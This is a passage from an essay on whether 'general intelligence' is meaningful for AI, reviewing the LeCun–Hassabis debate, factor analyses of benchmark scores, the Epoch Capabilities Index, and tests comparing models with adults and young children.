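The exponent in the second figure, 3.2 × 10¹⁵, is the number of bits assumed to be enough to describe every connection in a brain. It has 16 digits, while the exponent in the first line has more than 300,000, so a brain can follow only a vanishingly small share of the possible rules. LeCun has also imagined shuffling the signals from someone's eyes, so that signals from neighbouring points in the world arrive at distant places in the brain. The person would probably never learn to see well, because brain cells that process vision connect mostly to their neighbours.

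The calculation is correct, but it would make every computer just as specialised as a brain. Nearly all of the rules it counts are lists of answers without any pattern, which nobody has a reason to learn. The calculation shows that no finite mind is general if "general" means able to do everything. The shuffled eyes are better evidence, since a computer program that ignored the position of each point would easily cope with the shuffling.

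Hassabis's comparison with a Turing machine has the opposite fault, because it makes generality too easy to achieve. An ordinary laptop could also carry out any computation if it had unlimited memory, but it has no intelligence until somebody programs it. Hassabis needs evidence that brains can learn a wide range of things in a reasonable time. The history of science and engineering is good evidence of that, and LeCun does not dispute it.

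The two men disagreed less about existing AI. At Davos in January 2026, both said that today's language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, as Fortune (2026) reports, and Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" it. A few months later, he said at Google's developer conference that AGI was possible within five years.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun and three colleagues developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They say that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards. It is not very difficult to write a program that beats him. They argue that people consider themselves general because they cannot see their own blind spots.

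They would judge a definition of AI's long-term goal by whether the goal is achievable and consistent, and whether anyone can measure progress towards it. They think Legg and Hutter's definition fails because no system with finite resources could do well in all computable environments. They call Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent because it describes human abilities as general. OpenAI's definition, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, fails in their view because a tester would need an ever-growing list of jobs.

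The second criticism is mostly about a word. Hendrycks and colleagues specify which abilities they mean, and their test would work just as well under another name. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the word matters because it encourages researchers to imitate humans when they could aim for abilities that humans lack.

Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It can also adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. It does not need to have all these skills at once, as long as it can acquire each one when needed. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They say this is closest to Chollet's definition, though they object to his use of human intelligence as the reference point.

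They argue for specialisation partly from the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a program has to guess the next digit in a string of zeros and ones. If every string is equally likely, the next digit is equally likely to be zero or one whatever came before, so every way of guessing is right half the time. A program can do better only by assuming that some strings are more likely than others.

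This proves that every successful learner makes assumptions about the world, but not that the assumptions must be narrow. For example, assuming that simple patterns are common helps with both languages and chemistry. The more practical argument is that a system with limited capacity does worse at one task if it also has to learn unrelated ones. Goldfeder and colleagues write that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry, and give the example of AlphaFold, which succeeded because its makers designed it for one task.

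But they acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common. They also cite language models that send each input to a specialised part of the network as evidence for specialisation. This is evidence of specialisation inside the model, but to a user, such a model is still one system that can do many things.

Speed of learning is easier to measure than skill at everything, but it raises some of the same problems. Suppose one program learns to translate a new language in two hours and to plan a chemical synthesis in twenty hours, while another takes four hours and ten hours. Which learns faster overall depends on how much each skill counts. Goldfeder and colleagues count tasks beyond human reach only if they have "utility", which they deliberately leave undefined. They also don't settle whether speed means hours, examples or computing power, which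 matters because a program that practises on a million games overnight takes few hours but many examples.

SAI also departs less from the ladder than its name suggests. A system that could learn to beat people at any human task would rank above them as a learner however those tasks were weighted, much like Good's ultraintelligent machine. The main difference is that it would have to learn each task first.

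### Kelly and Gopnik

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Squirrels, for example, are better than us at remembering where they hid thousands of acorns. He expected engineers to build many kinds of mind, each good at different things, because no design can be the best at everything. Such trade-offs are real when resources are fixed, but one design can improve in every respect when resources grow. A modern phone takes better pictures than an early digital camera and calculates faster than an early desktop computer.

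Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, objects to including language models in the comparison. She regards them as a cultural technology that, like writing, printing and libraries, gives people access to what others have found out. In her view, asking whether a model is intelligent is like asking whether a library is. A library doesn't develop as a child does, so there would be no point in deciding whether a model was more like a toddler or a high-schooler. Her account explains well why models do well on subjects that people have written a lot about. It fits less well with Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where the model had to discover the rules itself.

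### What many dimensions leave standing

Kelly moves too quickly from the claim that intelligence has many dimensions to the conclusion that comparing intelligences is meaningless. Cities can be large in population, area or wealth, and there is no correct way to combine these. Whether Tokyo is bigger than New York depends on whether one compares population or wealth. Yet Tokyo is bigger than Oxford on all three measures, and it would be odd to call that comparison meaningless. People are more intelligent than mice for much the same reason, even if mice have a better sense of smell.

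A large number of dimensions does not make a ranking uninformative either. With ten abilities that all correlate at 0.4, the first principal component's share of the variance was 46%. With a thousand, it is:

(1 + 999 × 0.4) ÷ 1,000 = 40%

Adding more abilities hardly reduces the component's share further. If the thousand abilities were unrelated, the component would account for 0.1%, so the strength of the correlations matters far more than the number of abilities. If the correlations are 0.4 and scores follow bell curves, then of two people chosen at random, the one with the higher average will also do better on any particular test about 72% of the time. That is much better than the 50% expected by chance, but too unreliable for a decision like choosing a surgeon.

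Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly allow for this, saying that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. But they also cite Gardner to say that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in humans, which a century of test results contradicts. LeCun's claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence is true only if general intelligence means the ability to do everything. Under Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition, one system can be more general than another, and a person is plainly more general than Deep Blue.

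Their doubts about exact scores are much better founded. Correlations make the choice of weights matter less, but they don't determine which weights are correct. Schneider's argument that AI need not pass through a humanlike stage doesn't depend on the correlations.

The advice about odd failures and IQ scores holds for a related reason. We can infer a system's other abilities from a single result only if those abilities go together in that kind of system, and evidence from people cannot establish that they do in machines. Failures can still be informative. One miscounted tray of eggs means little, but if Astra fails most of the counting questions in a benchmark that people can solve, we can reasonably expect it to struggle with similar counting questions elsewhere.

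Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages over AI for as long as the two work differently inside. Different designs do make different strengths likely, but a machine's strengths could be very uneven without leaving people any advantage. It could be slightly better than the best humans at some human abilities and a thousand times better at the rest.

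## Whether AI test scores rise and fall together

Researchers study whether abilities go together in machines by collecting the scores of many AI models on many benchmarks and calculating how strongly the benchmarks correlate. Spearman did much the same with schoolchildren's marks, but data about people cannot settle the question for machines. The stronger the correlations, the less a ranking of models depends on how the benchmarks are weighted.

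Studies since 2023 have found that language models' scores correlate across tests, often more strongly than people's. Researchers disagree about why. A single scale works much less well when the comparison includes people.

### How strongly the scores correlate

In 2023, Ryan Burnell and three colleagues published an early study of the scores of 29 language models on 34 tasks (summarised in Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). They used exploratory factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables, or factors, that would produce the correlations between tasks, and attributes the rest of each score to error. They settled on three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). Comprehension was the largest, accounting for a third of the variance that the tasks shared.

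Their result was shaky, because 29 models are very few for this method. The three-factor solution scored 0.70 on a common measure of fit, for which psychologists usually want at least 0.90. Comprehension also correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, so there could be a general factor above all three, like the one Carroll put above the broad human abilities.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used a much larger sample in 2024. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They first tried to sort twelve benchmarks into human abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but the data did not fit this grouping. A general factor and a smaller factor for reading, writing and subject knowledge fitted better. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance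 in scores.

Ilić and Gignac call this factor achievement rather than intelligence. Krakauer explains that they found it close to crystallised knowledge (what someone has learned) and saw little evidence of fluid reasoning. But most of their benchmarks came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in dozens of subjects. Tests like these would show little fluid reasoning even if the models had plenty of it. The correlations alone cannot show whether a model remembered an answer or worked it out.

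Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks using principal axis factoring, a form of factor analysis that extracts factors only from the variance the tests share. They needed only one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance. Every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76.

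The researchers suspected that the benchmarks largely measured the same thing, so they also gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. The models' average on the new tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on ordinary benchmarks. The picture version of Raven's matrices was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09. This is surprising because in people, Raven's matrices are among the tests most closely related to the general factor. But with ten models at most, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

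Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as another coding test would.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for patterns in newer benchmark scores beyond general capability. The first, general component captured about half of the variance and had positive weights on the main benchmarks. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at acting on a computer over many steps but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the paper calls this component "Claudiness".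 It was barely larger than random data would produce. Epoch also estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the correlations look stronger than they are.

Kearns analyzed scores on 19 reasoning tasks, and Krakauer's main set has five benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, coding and two levels of mathematics.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor or component |
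|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and three colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 34 | 33% of the shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the shared variance |
| Epoch AI | models with at least 8 scores | benchmarks from 2023 or later | about half |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In people, the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores. This share depends on which tests and test-takers a study includes, so a higher share for models doesn't show that they have more general intelligence than people do. All five of Krakauer's benchmarks are written questions or exercises. Epoch's set also includes tests with videos, games and computer tasks, and its first component is much smaller. Including both very weak and very strong models makes the first component larger, because the strong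 models lead on almost every test, which raises the correlations.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses these correlations to give each model one number. It was designed to deal with benchmarks going out of date within a few years or even months. Old and new models are therefore tested on different benchmarks, and every old model would score near zero on a test hard enough for a new one.

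Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

- C is the model's capability, which is the same for every benchmark.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
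- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.
- σ is an S-shaped curve. It stays near 0% for models far too weak for the benchmark, climbs through the middle and flattens out near 100%.

In their results, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3. The formula predicts these scores:

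GPT-4: σ(3 × (1.60 − 2)) = σ(−1.2) = 23%

GPT-5: σ(3 × (2.65 − 2)) = σ(1.95) = 88%

A much easier or much harder benchmark would not show the difference between the two AI systems, because both would score close to 100% on the easier one and close to zero on the harder one.

C, D and α are not known in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimate them together by finding the values that best reproduce the available scores. Models that took several tests make it possible to compare models that took different ones. For example, if an old model took only an old test and a new model took only a new one, a third model's scores on both tests show how much harder the new test is, and so how far apart the other two models are. The 2025 analysis used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark.

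The test scores fix the relative distances between models, but the zero point and unit have to be chosen, as with degrees on a thermometer. Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It compares the index to an IQ test because both are meant to measure a broad ability rather than particular skills. Unlike an IQ score, an index score of 130 doesn't show where a model ranks within a population. Whether a ten-point gap represents the same difference in ability everywhere on the scale is a separate question.

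Ho and colleagues use a single number for simplicity, and say that it "of course" cannot capture everything a model can do. They checked how well this index reproduced the actual scores. It explained on average 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

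Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model might score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, which means it does as well on the mathematics tests as a typical model with an overall index of 160. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model can get a low overall index despite being very capable in its own field.

The method doesn't require anyone to choose weights by hand, but the choice of benchmarks still affects the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though every model's answers would stay the same. Their collection of benchmarks leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so the index probably does too.

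### Why a factor need not be a cause

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a pattern in test scores, from psychological g, a capacity that causes the pattern. This distinction applies equally to machines. Psychologists have proposed at least three ways the pattern could arise without a single general capacity.

Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that test scores could correlate without a general ability, after producing correlated "test scores" from throws of dice. On his sampling theory, the mind has a great many small, independent elements, and each test draws on some of them. If there are 1,000 elements and each test uses 400 chosen at random, two tests will share about 160, and their scores will correlate at about 160 ÷ 400 = 0.4. The first principal component of ten such tests would account for 46% of the variance, about what psychologists find in people, but it would reflect only the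 overlap between tests.

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, the theory that abilities start out separate and strengthen one another as they develop. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. According to the theory, the two abilities correlate by adulthood even though they had no common source.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, who also worked on Burnell's study of 29 models, published process overlap theory in 2016. They argue that every test requires several mental processes, and that almost all tests require a few of the same ones, such as controlling attention. Someone who is easily distracted will lose marks in arithmetic, reading and puzzles. Attention limits performance on so many tests that their scores correlate, even though attention is not general intelligence.

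If any of these theories is right, g is like a stock-market index, which falls when most shares fall but doesn't cause them to fall.

The same problem takes some new forms with AI models. Nearly all language models share a basic design, learn by predicting text, and train on overlapping collections of internet text. This couldn't explain why some do better than others if they had all learned the same text equally well, but a model that has learned more of it will have learned more chemistry, more law and more programming. Its scores would rise in all three because it had learned each subject, much as scores on Thomson's tests rise together because the tests share elements. Krakauer adds that AI companies know the benchmarks and work to improve their results on them, which people taking an IQ test normally can't do to the same extent.

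Epoch describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on apparently unrelated tasks, so a company that improves this ability makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and companies pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

In a deep world, a better model would usually be better even at tasks nobody had worked on, while in a contingent world it would improve at them only if somebody supplied suitable training. Epoch sees the "Claudiness" component as weak evidence for a contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and similar tasks, and Claude did not become equally outstanding at advanced mathematics. However, a company's special effort on one task doesn't rule out some transfer to others.

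Epoch suggests testing this by giving models an unusual task that has not leaked into their training data and checking whether the general component predicts their scores. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual. People also tend to notice and share benchmarks on which the best models do badly, so relying on the benchmarks that get attention would make the general component seem to fail as a predictor more often than it does.

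### Newer and larger models

AI test scores are correlated partly because companies keep releasing better models. Any two skills that have both improved will be correlated across models of different ages. Similarly, children's shoe size correlates with their vocabulary because both increase as they grow up. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age.

This invented example has four models in each of three years. Each cell gives a coding score, then a translation score.

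| Year | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20, 20 | 20, 30 | 30, 20 | 30, 30 |
| 2024 | 50, 50 | 50, 60 | 60, 50 | 60, 60 |
| 2025 | 80, 80 | 80, 90 | 90, 80 | 90, 90 |

Within each year, coding and translation scores are unrelated. In 2024, the models that were better at coding scored 50 and 60 for translation, and so did the worse ones. Across all twelve models, however, the two scores correlate at 0.96, and the first principal component accounts for 98% of the variance. Someone who analysed the whole table without the dates would find an almost perfect general factor.

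Epoch warns that its correlations are affected by how far apart in time the tested models were released. Some of its tests have results for models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Rankings can differ more between tests given only to recent models.

Krakauer measured how much of the general factor comes from this trend. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below it. The average correlation among his five benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Newness therefore explains some of the general factor in these 19 models, but a strong factor remains. If progress sped up at some point, a straight line would have missed part of the trend, so the first component's true share may be somewhat lower than 77%.

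Size is another likely cause, because companies often release large and small versions of a model at the same time, and the large one usually does better on most tests. Kearns examined the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks, including spotting sarcasm, following directions and tracking shuffled objects. Adjusting for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. If all the correlations were 0.48, the first component would still account for about half of the variance, which is close to the usual figure for people. However, many of these models are probably modified copies of one another, so they are not 4,395 independent cases.

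Kearns makes a stronger claim, that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for model size. The claim rests on a more elaborate analysis, in which size helps determine a model's abilities and scores follow an S-curve. In that analysis the single dominant factor disappears, and the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But a version that kept the S-curve and left out size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change seems to come from the S-curve rather than from allowing for size. Separate factors can also correlate with one another, so splitting the dominant factor does not rule out a general factor that explains those correlations.

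### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer also asked whether the general factor changes as companies adopt new methods. He divided the models into four groups by release date and analysed each group's scores on general knowledge, grade-school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding.

| Release period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
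| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer calls this the rise and fall of g. He argues that in 2023 the companies were all training larger networks on more text, so their models improved at everything together. Later they began to specialise. Some built models for coding, and others trained models to work through long chains of reasoning before answering, which helps more with hard mathematics than with general knowledge.

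This explanation is plausible, but the last group has only four models. Krakauer tested his other results by shuffling the scores at random, which destroys any real relation between benchmarks, and repeating the analysis 10,000 times. With seven models and four benchmarks, one shuffle in twenty gave a first component of at least 64%. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. The 64% is therefore compatible with either no general factor or one as strong as before. Krakauer says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

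The fall from 92% to 80% is also uncertain, because the two figures come from groups of only eight and seven models. In the group of seven, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.73. A single correlation of that size among seven models could reflect a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.96.

The correlations may also have fallen because the tests became too easy. By late 2024 the best models scored close to full marks on several benchmarks. When every model scores between 94% and 97%, the remaining differences come largely from badly written questions and luck, which do not correlate across tests. Krakauer notes that such a benchmark becomes useless for this kind of analysis. To tell whether the fall came from specialisation or from easy tests, researchers would need to give recent models harder ones.

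As further support for his account, Krakauer finds that after subtracting the first component from the scores on his five main benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores are negative. He infers that models gain one skill at the expense of another. However, the subtraction would produce negative correlations even without such a trade-off. The first component is almost a plain average of the five scores, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. If a model is above its own average in coding, it has to be below it somewhere else. With five benchmarks, the correlations must average about −1 ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.25, which is close to the −0.24 Krakauer reports.

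The remaining positive correlations are more informative because they suggest smaller groups of related skills beneath the general factor, as in the CHC model. Scores in competition mathematics still correlate with those in graduate-level science (0.59), and scores in grade-school arithmetic with those in coding (0.53). This evidence again comes from only 19 models.

### People and models on the same axes

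All these studies compare models with other models. Saying that a model has reached the level of a high-schooler or a PhD requires measuring people on the same scale. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, tried this in September 2026 by treating nine tiers of people, from an Average Human to a Committee of Domain Experts, as additional test-takers. Two of the tiers, High School Qualifier and High School Top Performer, seem to be competition entrants rather than typical pupils, judging by their names.

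A single index cannot rank people and models together. In the formula behind the Epoch index, a test-taker with a higher capability has a higher predicted score on every benchmark, whatever the benchmark's difficulty and slope. On GPQA Diamond, the Lab's figures are 0.22 for the Skilled Generalist, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing, and 0.946 for the best model, so the model must have the higher capability. But most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI puzzles, which ask for the rule behind a pattern of coloured squares, and many models do badly on them, so people must have a higher capability than those models. If the same model is ahead of people on science and behind them on puzzles, no pair of capability values can fit both results.

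The Lab built a version with one index, but it had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy. People have the advantage over AI on those tests, so leaving them out makes the single scale look better than it is.

Its main analysis instead gives each test-taker four abilities. Each benchmark has its own set of weights for the four, which say how much each ability counts, and the score follows an S-curve as before:

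expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here g is the score expected from guessing, the four θs are the test-taker's abilities, the four a's are the benchmark's weights and d is its difficulty. Suppose a person's ability is 2 for puzzles and −2 for science, while a model's is −1 for puzzles and 2 for science. One benchmark depends only on puzzles and another only on science, each with a weight of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0. The science test has four options, so its g is 0.25. The person scores 95% on puzzles and 29% on science, while the model scores 18% and 96%. With two abilities, the formula can put the person ahead on one benchmark and the model ahead on the other, which it could not do with a single index.

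The Lab identified the four abilities by finding weights that fitted the scores, then named each axis after the benchmarks that depended on it most. ADeLe's designers, by contrast, wrote their scales first.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI puzzles, simple physics in pictures | probably above the Average Human, below experts |
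| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, chemistry and biology questions, FrontierMath | above every human tier |
| Agentic capabilities | long software and office tasks | about level with the Skilled Generalist |
| Legacy question answering | older tests of reading and common sense | unknown, as no leading model has taken the tests that best define it |

The Lab points out that the benchmarks in the second row reward broad recall across a whole field, so the scores do not mean that models are better scientists than any committee of experts. A chemist who knows one area deeply will do badly on questions from the others. On one set of chemistry questions, people with a relevant PhD scored 0.43, and the best model scored 0.809.

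The Lab held back some scores and predicted them far more accurately with four axes than with one. The improvement was about thirty times its estimated margin of error. This is good evidence that a scale for both people and models needs more than one dimension, though it doesn't show that there are exactly four or that these are the right ones.

The data cover only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Ordinary people mostly took the easy tests and experts the hard ones, so a tier like Skilled Generalist combines different people from different studies. Because so many scores are missing, several sets of axes fitted the data equally well, and repeated runs of the analysis gave different answers.

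The Lab got a consistent set of axes by adding two assumptions. It required a Domain Expert to be at least as good as a Skilled Generalist on every axis, and a committee to be at least as good as one of its members. It also built in an expectation that each new model in a family would improve on the previous one, though the scores could outweigh this. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they partly determine the order. The analysis therefore cannot be evidence that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis, because the Lab required that result.

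Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently from the other six, mainly on the agentic axis. In those four, the best models would soon pass every human tier on the agentic axis but were still below the Average Human on fluid intelligence. In the other six, the best models had probably passed the Average Human on fluid intelligence and would reach the Domain Expert by spring 2027 if the recent trend continued. Both sets of runs fit the existing scores equally well, so testing more people would do more to settle where people stand than further analysis would. These placements leave out Astra's results on puzzles because OpenAI released it a few days after the end of August.

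Two test-takers at the same level on an axis can also have trouble with different things. Haznitrama and colleagues gave people and models a game in which tokens are hidden in boxes and the player should avoid reopening boxes known to be empty. People did almost perfectly when they could see a record of their moves, and slightly worse when they had to remember them. The models always had the record, but several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score on one picture version rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added text that contained no new information about the game.

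Across the three psychological tests, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse under the conditions where people also did worse. For the other eight models, the correlation with human scores was close to zero or negative. The human sample was small, with eleven people on two of the tests and nine on part of the third, but their results matched one another about as closely as the results of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched theirs.

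## Whether AI passes children's tests in the way children do

Haznitrama and colleagues found that most models struggle with different things than adults do. Comparisons with children can go further, because psychologists know roughly the order in which children develop abilities. If an AI system passes the tasks that children master early and fails the ones they master late, an age or school stage describes it fairly well. But a system that scores the same as a four-year-old might still lack a four-year-old's understanding, because it could have answered correctly for other reasons.

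### Piaget's stages and GPT-4's cognitive age

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget proposed the best-known order. He divided childhood into four stages, each with a new kind of thinking:

- Sensorimotor (birth to 2): babies learn through their senses and movements, and come to understand that a hidden object still exists.
- Preoperational (2 to 7): children use words and other symbols, but find it hard to take someone else's point of view.
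- Concrete operational (7 to 12): children reason systematically about real objects. They understand conservation, for example the fact that spreading out a row of coins doesn't change how many there are.
- Formal operational (from 12): they reason about hypothetical cases and abstract statements.

*CogLM* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) turns the theory into 1,220 multiple-choice questions on ten abilities. A first-stage question asks whether a ball is still on the table after someone covers it with a cloth. In the second stage, the test-taker chooses a present for a cousin who enjoys outdoor sports. A third-stage question asks when a plane took off if it landed at 10 a.m. after a six-hour flight, and some fourth-stage questions ask for a plan that obeys several rules.

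To convert scores into ages, the researchers gave people between 6 and 20 a shorter version with ten questions per ability. They received 207 completed questionnaires and kept 141, rejecting any that took less than ten minutes. They corrected each score for guessing:

corrected score = (share right − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n), where n is the number of options

Someone who gets 70% of four-option questions right has a corrected score of (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 60%. Pure guessing averages zero, and doing worse gives a negative score. Using 80% of the participants, the researchers then looked for the weighted sum of the four stage scores that best predicted age. Predicted and real ages correlated at 0.94 for the remaining participants, which is a good match, but there were only about 28 of them.

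| | OPT 6.7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist (stage 1) | −4 | 92 | 96 | 100 |
| Empathy (stage 2) | −3 | 86 | 90 | 84 |
| Conservation (stage 3) | 14 | 66 | 90 | 98 |
| Finding a general rule (stage 3) | 11 | 64 | 79 | 92 |
| Deduction (stage 4) | −1 | 28 | 99 | 100 |
| Planning (stage 4) | 14 | 7 | 59 | 96 |
| Equivalent age | 6.5 | 16.1 | 20.0 | 21.5 |

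GPT-3.5 fits Piaget's order well, since its scores fall from one stage to the next. GPT-4 does not, because it is nearly perfect at deduction but clearly weaker at finding the rule behind a series of numbers, a skill from an earlier stage. OPT 6.7B, a small model from Meta, scores 64 on questions such as what colour snow is, but does no better than chance on tests about hidden objects, which babies understand before they can talk.

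The equivalent ages hide these differences. GPT-3.5 counts as a 16-year-old although it can hardly plan, because its other scores make up for that in the weighted sum. The ages are also least reliable for weak models. Nobody under six took the test, so the formula has no data from Piaget's first stage and covers only the end of his second.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model's later abilities depend on its earlier ones. They told GPT-3.5 that it lacked one ability and then retested it on all ten. When they told it that it lacked the idea that hidden objects still exist, many of its other scores fell too. They concluded that models' abilities build on one another much as people's do. But the instruction also told the model to imagine being a child under two, which would presumably lead it to get other questions wrong even if its abilities didn't depend on one another.

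### Moravec's paradox and core knowledge

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could already do well on intelligence tests and at checkers, but nobody could give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He attributed this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort and don't notice how much processing it takes. Abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard, but may need far less processing. If Moravec was right, machines should tend to gain abilities in roughly the reverse of a child's order.

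AI has often mastered skills that children find hard before skills they find easy, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Sometimes, though, the order is the same. GPT-2 could write plausible sentences years before any language model was good at algebra, and children also talk before they learn algebra. People are more likely to remember the cases that surprised them, so the paradox can seem more general than it is.

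*The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) connects the paradox with another weakness, which is that a model may solve a hard problem and then fail when a small detail changes. The paper argues that children avoid both problems because they build complex abilities on simple ones. They start from what psychologists call core knowledge, a basic grasp of objects, actions, number, space and other people that appears very early in life. Language models learn from text, so they can pick up advanced skills without this foundation, and these skills may fail in unfamiliar conditions.

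As evidence, Luo and colleagues cite tests of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It came close to human performance at understanding people's intentions, which children manage at six or seven at the earliest. But it failed badly at working out how something looks from another person's position, which children can do by about three. Larger models were no better at this than smaller ones.

These results are good evidence of a gap, but the explanation needs more support. It assumes that complex abilities in a machine rest on the same simple ones as in a person, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false. A pocket calculator divides perfectly without any idea of quantity. Astra is a harder case for them because it is bad at counting eggs and other objects in pictures but very good at research-level mathematics. If a poor grasp of number made advanced mathematics fragile, Astra should be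 much worse at such mathematics. They could answer that Astra understands number but doesn't see the eggs, but then what it lacks is something in vision that its mathematics doesn't depend on.

They see no reason why language models of the current design could not acquire core knowledge, and they propose generating large numbers of training examples to teach it.

### Picture tests that young children pass

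*KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024), a study that Alison Gopnik co-authored, uses tasks that a three-year-old can do. The test-taker sees a household object or toy before and after a change. For example, it doubles in size, or another one appears beside it. They say what kind of change it was and exactly how the object changed, then pick the picture in which a new object has changed in the same way.

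Forty-two children aged three to five each did ten of these tasks. OpenAI's o1, the strongest of four models, did worse than the children at applying a change in number or a mirror reflection to a new object. Three of the models, including o1, did better than the children at recognising that an object had changed colour or turned. Models that correctly identified a change often still failed to apply it to a new object, even when the researchers gave them the rule.

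The same study contains some evidence that tasks get harder for o1 in a similar order as for children. o1 did best with colour and size, which babies notice before they master rotation or number. It also tended to make more mistakes where the children did, and where adults took longer to answer. So a model can have difficulty with the same tasks as a child and still do worse than the child on some of them. The study tested a version of o1 from December 2024, so its scores don't show what current models can do.

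In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 388 questions that need hardly any language or knowledge, such as following a tangled line, counting stacked blocks or finding two identical shapes. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%.

The comparison with children used only 20 of the questions, so that a class could finish in 45 minutes. Twenty children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12 took this shorter test. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds and about 20 points below the six-year-olds. These placements are rough, because each question is worth five points and all the children came from one school population.

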